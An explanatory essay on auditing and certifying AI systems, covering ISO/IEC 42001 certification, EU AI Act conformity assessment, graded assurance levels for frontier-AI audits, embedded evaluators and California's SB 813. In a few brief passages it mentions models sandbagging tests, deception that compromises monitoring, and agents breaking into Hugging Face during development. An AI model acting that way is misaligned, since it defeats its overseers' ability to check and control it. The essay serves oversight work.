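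A certifier that competes on price will be tempted to send fewer people for fewer days. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore has a mandatory annex on audit time, and another annex gives examples of the calculation. A certifier can't outsource the audit to another firm or use a preliminary visit to justify a shorter audit.

Certifiers also need insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. It covers losses that arise when a certified organisation breaches its duties under ISO/IEC 42001, but not product liability, so it isn't meant to compensate an applicant whom the CV tool rejected unfairly.

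Current totals are hard to find for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and for the bodies accredited to issue them. BSI's announcement names one client and gives no count. These totals matter because much of the case for this approach depends on wide acceptance. A buyer would also want to know how often certifiers refuse or withdraw a certificate.

### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

The AI Act requires every high-risk system to undergo a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must complete the assessment before putting the system on the market. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act.

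| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as some face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

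The CV tool falls in the second row. Its maker checks its own quality management system, compares its technical file with the Act's requirements and confirms that it developed the tool as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts a CE mark on the tool. No outsider takes part, so this is not an independent audit, although an applicant who saw the mark could easily assume it was. Regulators can demand the file later and fine the company.

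The Act's preamble justifies this as an arrangement for an initial phase, on the grounds that professional certifiers have more experience with product safety than with risks of this kind. That may be true, but excluding certifiers also prevents them from gaining experience with these risks.

A notified body does much more than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. It examines the quality management system and the technical file, and it can access the provider's training and testing data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it can ask for more or run its own. It can also access the trained model, but only after other reasonable means have failed.

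For regulated products, the assessment that the product already needs also covers the requirements on AI. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also followed harmonised standards, or substitutes called common specifications, for all the Act's requirements on the AI system. The amendment moves machinery out of this arrangement and into the machinery sector's own rules.

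### The technical file

Both self-assessment and the notified body's work depend on the technical file, whose contents Annex IV of the Act lists. For the CV tool, the maker would have to describe:

- the tool's purpose, its version and how it fits with other software
- the main design choices, and where the training data came from and how the maker selected and cleaned them
- how a recruiter can oversee the tool and interpret its ranking
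- the tests, with signed and dated reports, including accuracy for particular groups and any potentially discriminatory effects
- why the chosen measures of performance are appropriate
- the risk management system, later changes to the tool, and the plan for monitoring it after sale
- which harmonised standards the maker applied, or how else it met the requirements

This list is demanding. Its item on measures of performance requires the maker to justify in writing its choice between an impact ratio for interviews and one for hires. But the maker keeps the file for the authorities and does not have to publish it, so the applicant won't see the justification.

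Smaller companies can give the same information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. In its July amendment, the European Union extended this option to "small mid-caps", firms too large to meet the usual definition of a small business.

### How a standard comes to count as compliance

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative" and accuracy must be "appropriate". The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to define such terms in technical detail, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. A finished standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a system that conforms to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

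A provider doesn't have to follow the standard, and a regulator can still show that a system that follows it breaks the law. But a provider that doesn't follow the standard has to prove compliance some other way, so most will probably follow it.

The drafting is well behind schedule. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The committee missed that deadline and a second in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, arrived in October 2026. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The rest were still in development that month.

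EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, so it is closer in subject to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a test of the CV tool. It doesn't specify how representative the data must be or how accurate the ranking must be. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so a certificate under it creates no presumption of compliance with the Act.

The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points their developers to a voluntary code of practice. According to European Parliament Research, the code can't give the same presumption of conformity as standards.

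### New dates, and too few assessors

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. According to the amendment, the reasons were late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

The delay could last longer for some systems. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without further certification. The full rules apply once it significantly changes the design. The maker of the CV tool therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major changes afterwards, even if the tool needs fixing.

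It is also unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act, but the amendment includes several measures to speed up designation. A body that already assesses medical devices, for example, can use a single application and assessment for both laws where the device law provides for one. Each designation will include codes for the products and types of AI the body is competent to assess.

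Meanwhile, existing notified bodies for products can assess the AI in those products if they have already shown that they meet certain requirements. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes their power to assess AI in the meantime as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If so, it ends about six months before the rules for products apply, and states will need to process the applications fairly quickly.

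National authorities are also still getting organised. The TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement from the association of German certifiers, welcomed the upper house's clearance of Germany's implementing law, which makes the federal network agency responsible for market surveillance. The association wants the government to build up surveillance capacity quickly. Its members sell certification, but effective surveillance matters most for systems that no certifier will examine.

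### A certificate for the company, mistaken for one for the product

Every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. This is a sensible precaution, but few customers read certificates, and even certifiers can blur the difference between auditing a management system and validating a tool. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors don't validate tools, but BSI supports its case for auditing management systems with a survey in which 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them.

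A defender of certifying a firm's management could argue that management matters more than any one test because AI systems change so often. A product certificate covers one version, while a firm with good procedures should also catch faults in the next. This is a fair point about firms that update their software every month, but it offers less reassurance to someone the current version has just rejected.

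The two kinds of certificate can also work together. ISO/IEC allow a product certifier to rely on an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so that nobody audits the same procedures twice. The difficult part is then assessing the product. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a scheme they developed with the certification company CertX to certify AI systems themselves. The 38 laws, standards and guidance documents they analysed gave no clear instructions on which methods and metrics to use, so they identified 95 technical methods for assessing properties such as robustness and explainability.

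Their scheme turns each objective into specific tasks. To show that a system performs well, for instance, the company must choose suitable metrics, state the results it expects on its training and test data, and justify the choice. The certifier has more to examine than in a management audit, but the company still proposes the metrics and expected results. Fairness was only a planned addition when Forster and colleagues wrote, so a certificate for the CV tool would not have covered whether it was fair, which is what applicants most need to know.

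### Standards that arrive late

European standards take six years on average. In October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting this to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Even that is slow for AI, since work on a four-year standard finished at the end of 2026 would have begun just after ChatGPT was released.

Management standards become outdated more slowly because they prescribe a process. A rule that a firm must assess risks before each release applies equally to an AI agent that books travel and a program that ranks CVs. But the rule lasts because it is vague, and a standard precise enough to determine whether a particular agent is safe would become outdated much faster.

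The Commission could also use common specifications when standards aren't ready, and its proposal would let companies rely on interim drafts in some cases. These measures should help, but they don't remove the underlying problem in the AI Act. Legislators postponed legal duties because a technical committee was late, which gives companies that would rather not comply a reason to hope that committees will keep working slowly.

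### Who writes the standards

Critics also object that companies dominate the committees. Drafting takes years of meetings, and a large firm can pay an engineer to attend them all, while a charity or trade union usually can't. Two recent moves suggest that EU institutions take this worry seriously, though neither proves that companies have skewed a standard in their favour. The Commission's October proposal aims to widen participation, but The Brussels Times mentions only smaller firms as beneficiaries. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the AI standards are written, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

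Certifiers also have an interest here. BSI assembled the British experts who helped to write ISO/IEC 42006, sells the standard, and certifies companies under its rules. One might criticise ForHumanity for a similar combination of roles. The main differences are that BSI answers to a separate accreditation body and that delegates from other countries also had a say in the standard's text.

The usual reply is that standards need people who know how the technology works, and most of them work in industry. The Commission also has to accept a harmonised standard before it has any legal effect. This reply is persuasive for questions such as how to log a system's errors. It is weaker when the question is how large a gap in results between men and women is tolerable, because engineers have no special authority on that and their employers may have a lot to lose.

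## Graded opinions from auditors with deep access

A certificate doesn't normally show how confident the auditor was. A buyer might see little difference between a certificate based on two days of reading a firm's documents and one based on six months of testing its software. Supporters of graded opinions want auditors to publish a conclusion and how much confidence it deserves. They also think auditors need deep access to a company before they can be confident about it.

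### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants already give opinions at two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and reports finding nothing to suggest that the information is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state that the information is right in every respect that matters to a reader, though this is not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear power also use the idea of reasonable assurance.

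Suppose the maker of the CV tool publishes an impact ratio of 0.75 for interviews. For limited assurance, an auditor might read the calculation, question the staff who did it and report that they found no reason to doubt the figure. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might recalculate the ratio from the applicants' records and confirm it.

The level of assurance is separate from the verdict. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

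### The criterion audit, step by step

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, which turned Local Law 144 into 14 criteria, calls its method the "criterion audit". It requires standardised criteria and trained, accredited auditors, and runs as follows:

1. The auditor scopes the system, using a questionnaire or interviews to learn how it works and, for example, whether anyone has tested it for bias.
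2. The auditee submits documents for the criteria. The auditor decides provisionally whether they meet each criterion, and can ask for more documents or for interviews.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence.
4. At least part of the result becomes public, including whatever a reader needs to understand whether the system complies with the law.

A system complies only if it satisfies all the criteria, so the result is much like ForHumanity's pass or fail. The *Framework* calls for a definite outcome because the people who rely on an audit have to act on it.

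But a pass under this method may not show how strong the evidence was. The auditor may either run the tests or check tests the auditee ran, so two hiring tools could pass the same criteria on evidence of very different strength.

### What Brundage and colleagues would audit

Brundage and colleagues propose audits for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. An auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security, such as a claim that it tests every model for hacking ability before release. The auditor would also judge the company's systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model that staff use internally can do harm before any customer sees it.

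Auditors could define their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating those the company had picked. For the CV tool, the auditor would then choose the acceptable impact ratio instead of the employer's ethics committee. This conflicts somewhat with the usual definition of an audit, in which the criteria exist before the work starts. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as problems emerge. Auditors could still guard against bias by writing down each metric before they run the test.

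### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, from outside, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
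| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside the models, all relevant staff, and major decisions as they happen | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
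| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus the computing hardware, with unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities and can switch the model's safety filters on and off. The auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Accountants call this level of assurance "limited", and some other fields wouldn't call such a light engagement an audit.

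At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, compares its release decisions with its written policy, checks that customers get the model that was audited, and looks for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The auditor can then give a positive conclusion, for example that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model.

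An AAL-3 auditor could examine any system or decision. The company would have to account for its computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as a gap in its records. AAL-4 draws on methods for verifying arms-control treaties, and might one day be used to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. It would involve several independent teams, bounties for whistleblowers and destructive tests of some hardware to look for tampering.

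Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They concede that both levels are better at catching mistakes than fraud. So the audits that companies are likely to get soon would still depend on the companies being fairly honest, much as ForHumanity's do, but the auditors would disclose this in their reports.

### What the report must contain

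Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow a standard structure:

- the scope of the audit
- the level of assurance
- the conclusions
- the reasoning behind them
- recommendations

The report should also state the assumptions its conclusions depend on, such as the model's version and safety settings. A conclusion would lapse when one of its main assumptions stopped being true. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do.

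Before publication, the company could correct factual errors in the report and fix the problems the auditor found. Fixing problems early is good for safety, but it will tend to make published reports more favourable than the auditor's initial findings. The public might get only a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full text.

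### Who supports this, and what audits have achieved

*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and staff of universities, policy institutes and organisations that test models. A listed author doesn't necessarily endorse every claim in the paper. Several work for organisations that could expect to carry out these audits, so they have a stake in the idea, but they are also among the people who know most about auditing AI systems.

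Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that some recent assessments had reached AAL-1. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 with some investment, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. No auditor seems to have published a claim of AAL-2 or above.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, probably came closest to an AAL-2 audit when it investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the investigation for eleven weeks from August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The length and depth of access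 resemble AAL-2, but METR estimated one quantity rather than auditing the whole company.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A pass-or-fail criterion set at two would have been much less informative, because the auditor would have had to report only that the factor had not reached two, leaving out how close it was.

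METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automating its research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

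### Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. Outsiders would need a way to check that companies had slowed down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

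Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

The main argument for working inside the company is timing. Outside evaluators have often seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing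 models. It says the problem arose during development, long before a final test could have caught it.

Companies have begun to give outside evaluators more access. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees had workspace and company equipment at Anthropic by October. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo, is placing six people there for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Their access is limited to an agreed scope, but Apollo may publicly explain those limits. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

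Access alone does not produce a graded opinion. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. If one team reports no serious problems at Anthropic and another reports the same at OpenAI, readers can't tell whether the two teams looked equally hard. Something like the AALs would help with this, so the two proposals complement each other fairly well.

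### People, friends and redactions

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive". Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than an auditor without any, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

This objection seems right about auditing, but it is weaker against these proposals. Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews even at AAL-1, and Amodei's evaluators would work alongside the staff. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 researchers and others, asks companies to allow candid one-to-one conversations with relevant employees.

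Access to staff creates a different problem, because it's hard for an auditor to get to know a company well and still keep a distance from it. Chiodo also worries that auditors with a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks will come to see the staff as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

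Some measures could partly reduce the risk of capture. Companies could rotate evaluators, as American law requires for the lead partner on a financial audit. Colleagues who never work at the company could write the final opinion. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would limit the influence of any one friendly team. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are encouraging, but the employee-like access began only in October, and capture would probably take longer to show.

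Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The law requires those supervisors to be there, and they are backed by large fines. Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably stop doing so. Two months later, Amodei (2026) in effect replied in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation that would include auditing and embedded evaluators. Karpf's objection remains valid until such a law passes.

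Chiodo also objects to redactions. He told Krywko that a company has "already lost the game in terms of safety" if its first proposal reserves the right to hold things back. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, despite the rule against hiding bad news.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

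This outcome partly supports both sides. Anthropic did not suppress an uncomfortable conclusion, and readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't check METR's reasoning, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. A regulator with the full report could check it for them. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress ask to see the report.

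### Using a graded opinion

An employer choosing between CV tools can easily act on a pass, but would find it harder to act on moderate assurance about the vendor's release procedure and limited assurance about the tool's impact ratio. Many buyers would probably look only at the level of assurance, and might take "high assurance" to mean "very safe" when it means the auditor is very sure. A vendor could encourage this mistake, much as it can with a certificate for its management system.

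Courts would have a similar difficulty. If a rejected applicant sued the employer, the applicant could easily show a judge that the system had failed a criterion. With a graded opinion, each side could quote the parts that supported its case. Courts routinely weigh uncertain expert evidence, so they could cope, but the case would take longer and cost more.

On the other hand, a buyer can turn a graded opinion into a pass or fail, but can't recover a grade from a pass-or-fail certificate. A hospital might require AAL-2 with no serious findings, while a firm that wants help writing newsletters might accept AAL-1. With a pass-or-fail certificate, whoever wrote the criteria has already set the threshold for both buyers.

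Auditors could also combine the two approaches by giving a yes or no on each claim and stating how sure they are. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes part of this approach, asking evaluators to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and to report publicly. For the CV tool, an auditor might confirm with reasonable assurance that the firm calculated its impact ratio correctly, and report with only limited assurance that the tool doesn't infer applicants' ages. This would be easier to use than an overall grade and would still show where the evidence is weak.

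### Too few auditors

A shortage of experts may limit deep audits more than any of this. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. These people are in demand elsewhere. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as their neighbours at AI companies will eventually apply to work there.

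METR's investigation of one question at one company took two and a half people eleven weeks, a little over half a person-year. An AAL-2 audit would cover many more questions, and an AAL-3 audit would continue for years.

Money is probably not the main constraint. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, which is also supplying evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. At $200 million a year, each could fund dozens of AAL-3 audits costing several million dollars apiece. But under Brundage and colleagues' rules, someone other than the auditee has to pay for an AAL-3 audit, so Anthropic could pay to train auditors but not for an AAL-3 audit of itself. New auditors also need time to learn the work, and the models they will judge are changing faster than most people can train.

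## The case against relying on audits

Two groups object to relying on audits, and they want nearly opposite things. Trade associations say AI auditing is too immature for governments to build on, and would prefer that companies assess themselves. Some researchers and campaigners say companies already have too much control over their audits, and want outsiders to investigate AI systems without asking permission.

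### Are audits premature?

The trade associations recently argued their case in California, where a bill, SB 813, proposed that the state designate qualified AI auditors, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed the bill in a letter of 25 August. Its members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, which sells hiring software. Many members would have to pay for audits, although one, the accounting firm EY, also sells them.

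By then the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had dropped a planned standards commission and made clear that no company would need an audit. The Alliance welcomed these changes but still thought the state was acting in the wrong order. California would start designating auditors before it had a general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited, and before it had decided which uses of AI deserved an audit.

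The Alliance also argued that methods differ with the type of system, the risk, the setting and the purpose of the assessment. Comparing selection rates in a CV tool has little in common with checking whether a chatbot will help a hacker. A state that designates auditors now might lock in existing methods. One reply is that the state need not choose methods. Deb (2026), writing in support on behalf of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, described a scheme in which California sets outcomes such as safety and privacy, and independent experts verify them. That leaves room for different methods, but it makes the experts' competence matter more.

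The Alliance's letter is most convincing on competence. The bill required a state agency to consider whether an applicant can assess risks, employs experts and manages conflicts of interest. It did not require minimum experience, a track record, accreditation or independent validation of the applicant's methods. Customers and judges might trust an IVO simply because the state had designated it. Still, this is an argument for stricter rules, which the agency could write.

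The Alliance would prefer California to use international standards. The bill called for the agency to align with existing standards only "to the extent practicable", so its rules could diverge from them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), TechNet, another trade group, pointed to separate schemes in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that companies could face several incompatible sets of best practices. That would be a real problem, but if California deferred to ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no minimum impact ratio, an applicant still wouldn't know whether a CV tool is fair.

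The Alliance's last objection was that the threat of lawsuits would make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. Under the bill, if someone sued over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system against an "identified" standard would be relevant to the case. The bill didn't specify who would identify these standards or how. If a rejected applicant sued an employer whose competitors had all had their CV tools audited, the applicant's lawyer would ask why this employer had not done the same. The Alliance expected companies to buy audits defensively, and it wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence.

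The prediction seems plausible, but not everyone would see it as a problem. Falco and colleagues hoped in 2021 that courts would treat an audit as part of reasonable care. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), so California's experience may show how much pressure a voluntary scheme creates.

### The Chamber of Commerce, and a circular argument

The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar case in July 2025 against AB 1405, a bill to create a public register of AI auditors. Its representative Laura Bennett told senators that a register without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality and will breed distrust". The quotation comes from an AI-written summary of the hearing, Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), and may not be exact. A coalition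 that included the Chamber also feared high costs and leaks of confidential information. It wanted the state to encourage voluntary audits or self-assessments first, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025).

In 2026 the Chamber opposed SB 813 unless legislators amended it. It objected mainly to the planned commission, arguing that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field to oversee standards for all of them. The senator later dropped the commission, so this objection at least had some effect.

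The Business Software Alliance has raised two objections that are hard to satisfy together. In 2025 it was concerned about compulsory audits, partly because no robust framework governed auditors' conduct (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025, analysis of AB 1405). In 2026 it opposed a framework for auditors, partly because the state had not made audits compulsory. Each objection is reasonable alone, but a legislature that accepted both would neither require audits nor create a framework for auditors. The Alliance could answer that international bodies are already building the framework. ISO/IEC 42006 partly supports this answer because it sets minimum qualifications for certifiers, but it covers only audits of management systems.

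Standards also probably won't mature while nobody uses them. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the right standards for third-party tests weren't obvious, and that the way to learn was to try out a testing regime. By June 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, wanted compulsory third-party testing for models above a threshold of computing power. Although OpenAI belongs to the Alliance, it publicly supported an Illinois bill that requires large frontier developers to have annual audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports all three positions, which suggest that the trade associations don't speak for the whole industry.

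### Letting companies assess themselves

The Alliance supports laws that require companies to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI.

A risk management programme is a repeatable process for finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life. A company could base its programme on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. An impact assessment examines the risks a particular system poses to the public, and the developer and the company using the system would each do one. For the CV tool, the developer might cover the training data and the scoring, while the employer covers how recruiters use the ranked list. Many companies already do impact assessments for privacy, so they would know how to start.

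The obvious objection is that the company would then be judging itself. If the developer decides that an impact ratio of 0.75 is acceptable, a rejected applicant can't tell whether an independent expert would have agreed. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group that supported AB 1405, argued that important systems need independent verification. It cited automated systems for unemployment benefits and health insurance with error rates above 90%, and said that audits "may have" caught the errors before people lost out. The group was right to be cautious, because an audit of the wrong part of those systems would have missed the errors.

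Self-assessment and auditing can work together. An outside auditor could check whether the developer's impact assessment is accurate and complete, which would cost less than starting from scratch. The Alliance's proposal is a good start, but it leaves out this outside check, which is the part outsiders could rely on.

### Audit-washing

Other critics worry less about immature methods than about who controls the audits. "Audit-washing" means using a narrow or friendly audit to deflect public criticism. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes it as a way for powerful interests to look accountable without being so. For example, if an audit examined only a CV tool's ranked list and not how recruiters used it, the employer could still truthfully advertise the tool as independently audited.

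*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes how HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its tests for graduates and other early-career applicants, and set the scope itself. HireVue later announced changes, including an end to its analysis of applicants' faces, but only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis and found the audit too general to support any specific demand.

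*Outsider Oversight* notes that companies may be able to choose which audit findings to share and which to keep behind a nondisclosure agreement. If ten companies commission audits and only the six with good results publish them, the public will see no failures.

The law can also reward a friendly audit. An early version of SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harms caused by certified AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2025). CalMatters describes the protection more narrowly, as a presumption of reasonable care that an injured person could try to rebut. Legislators dropped the protection. But the clause on lawsuits that worries the Business Software Alliance could also help companies, because an employer could show the court a favourable audit.

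*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that traditional auditors, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital largely drive the field. On this view, audit-washing can happen without anyone being dishonest, because auditors who need clients will tend to develop the kind of audit that clients want to buy.

### The 2022 survey of auditors

Worries like these led to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, one of the first broad surveys of the field. Three researchers with the Algorithmic Justice League catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits or was directly relevant to them. They received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten industry leaders. They warned that without common standards, outsiders can't easily verify claims that a system has been audited, and that such claims may increase harm.

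People often cite the survey against audits, but Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, recommended that governments make independent audits compulsory, against clearly defined standards. They also wanted:

- notice to people when an algorithm helps to decide about them
- disclosure of key findings, so that others can review the audit
- reporting of real harms, with a way to respond to them
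- a direct role in audits for the people most likely to suffer harm
- evaluation, and possibly accreditation, of the auditors

Most of this would make audits more demanding. The trade associations agree with some of it, particularly on standards and checking auditors, but draw the opposite conclusion about whether to require audits now.

### Audits without the company's consent

If companies shape the audits they pay for, one response is for outsiders to investigate the companies without being invited. Birhane and colleagues tried to find out which audits lead to changes. They counted any independent assessment aimed at accountability as an audit, including journalism. They collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, mostly by going through conference proceedings, and then examined selected law firms, consultancies, news organisations, campaign groups and government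 agencies.

Researchers found that journalists' audits had the most impact. Work by ProPublica and The Markup, two investigative news organisations, contributed to a settlement that made Facebook stop using one of its advertising tools for housing. It also helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. Campaigners had successes too, such as the injunction the American Civil Liberties Union won in Idaho against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities. The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear.

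Academic audits often had no clear effect either. Among studies of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" but only 14% mentioned "accountability". Birhane and colleagues think academics concentrate on measurement and neglect discovering harms beforehand and publicising results afterwards.

This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that uninvited audits are generally more effective than paid ones. Birhane and colleagues chose two of the most prominent news organisations, whose successes are public, and compared them with consultancies whose work is often confidential. Journalists also tend to start from a tip that something is wrong, and several of the successes needed a court or a government department to act on the investigators' findings. Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's goals, design, scope and communication can matter much more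 than the type of auditor.

The investigators' methods are often ingenious. The Markup asked volunteers to share data from their Facebook feeds, and trained a model to predict where Amazon would rank products. Ordinary users can find problems as well. In 2020 users noticed that Twitter's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed it.

For the CV tool, a researcher could send employers pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, then count the invitations to interview. This would measure the combined effect of the software and the recruiters, which a narrow audit misses. But the researcher couldn't see the ranked list, so the employer could blame the recruiters and the software firm could dispute the method. Uninvited auditors also risk retaliation and have no right to the company's data.

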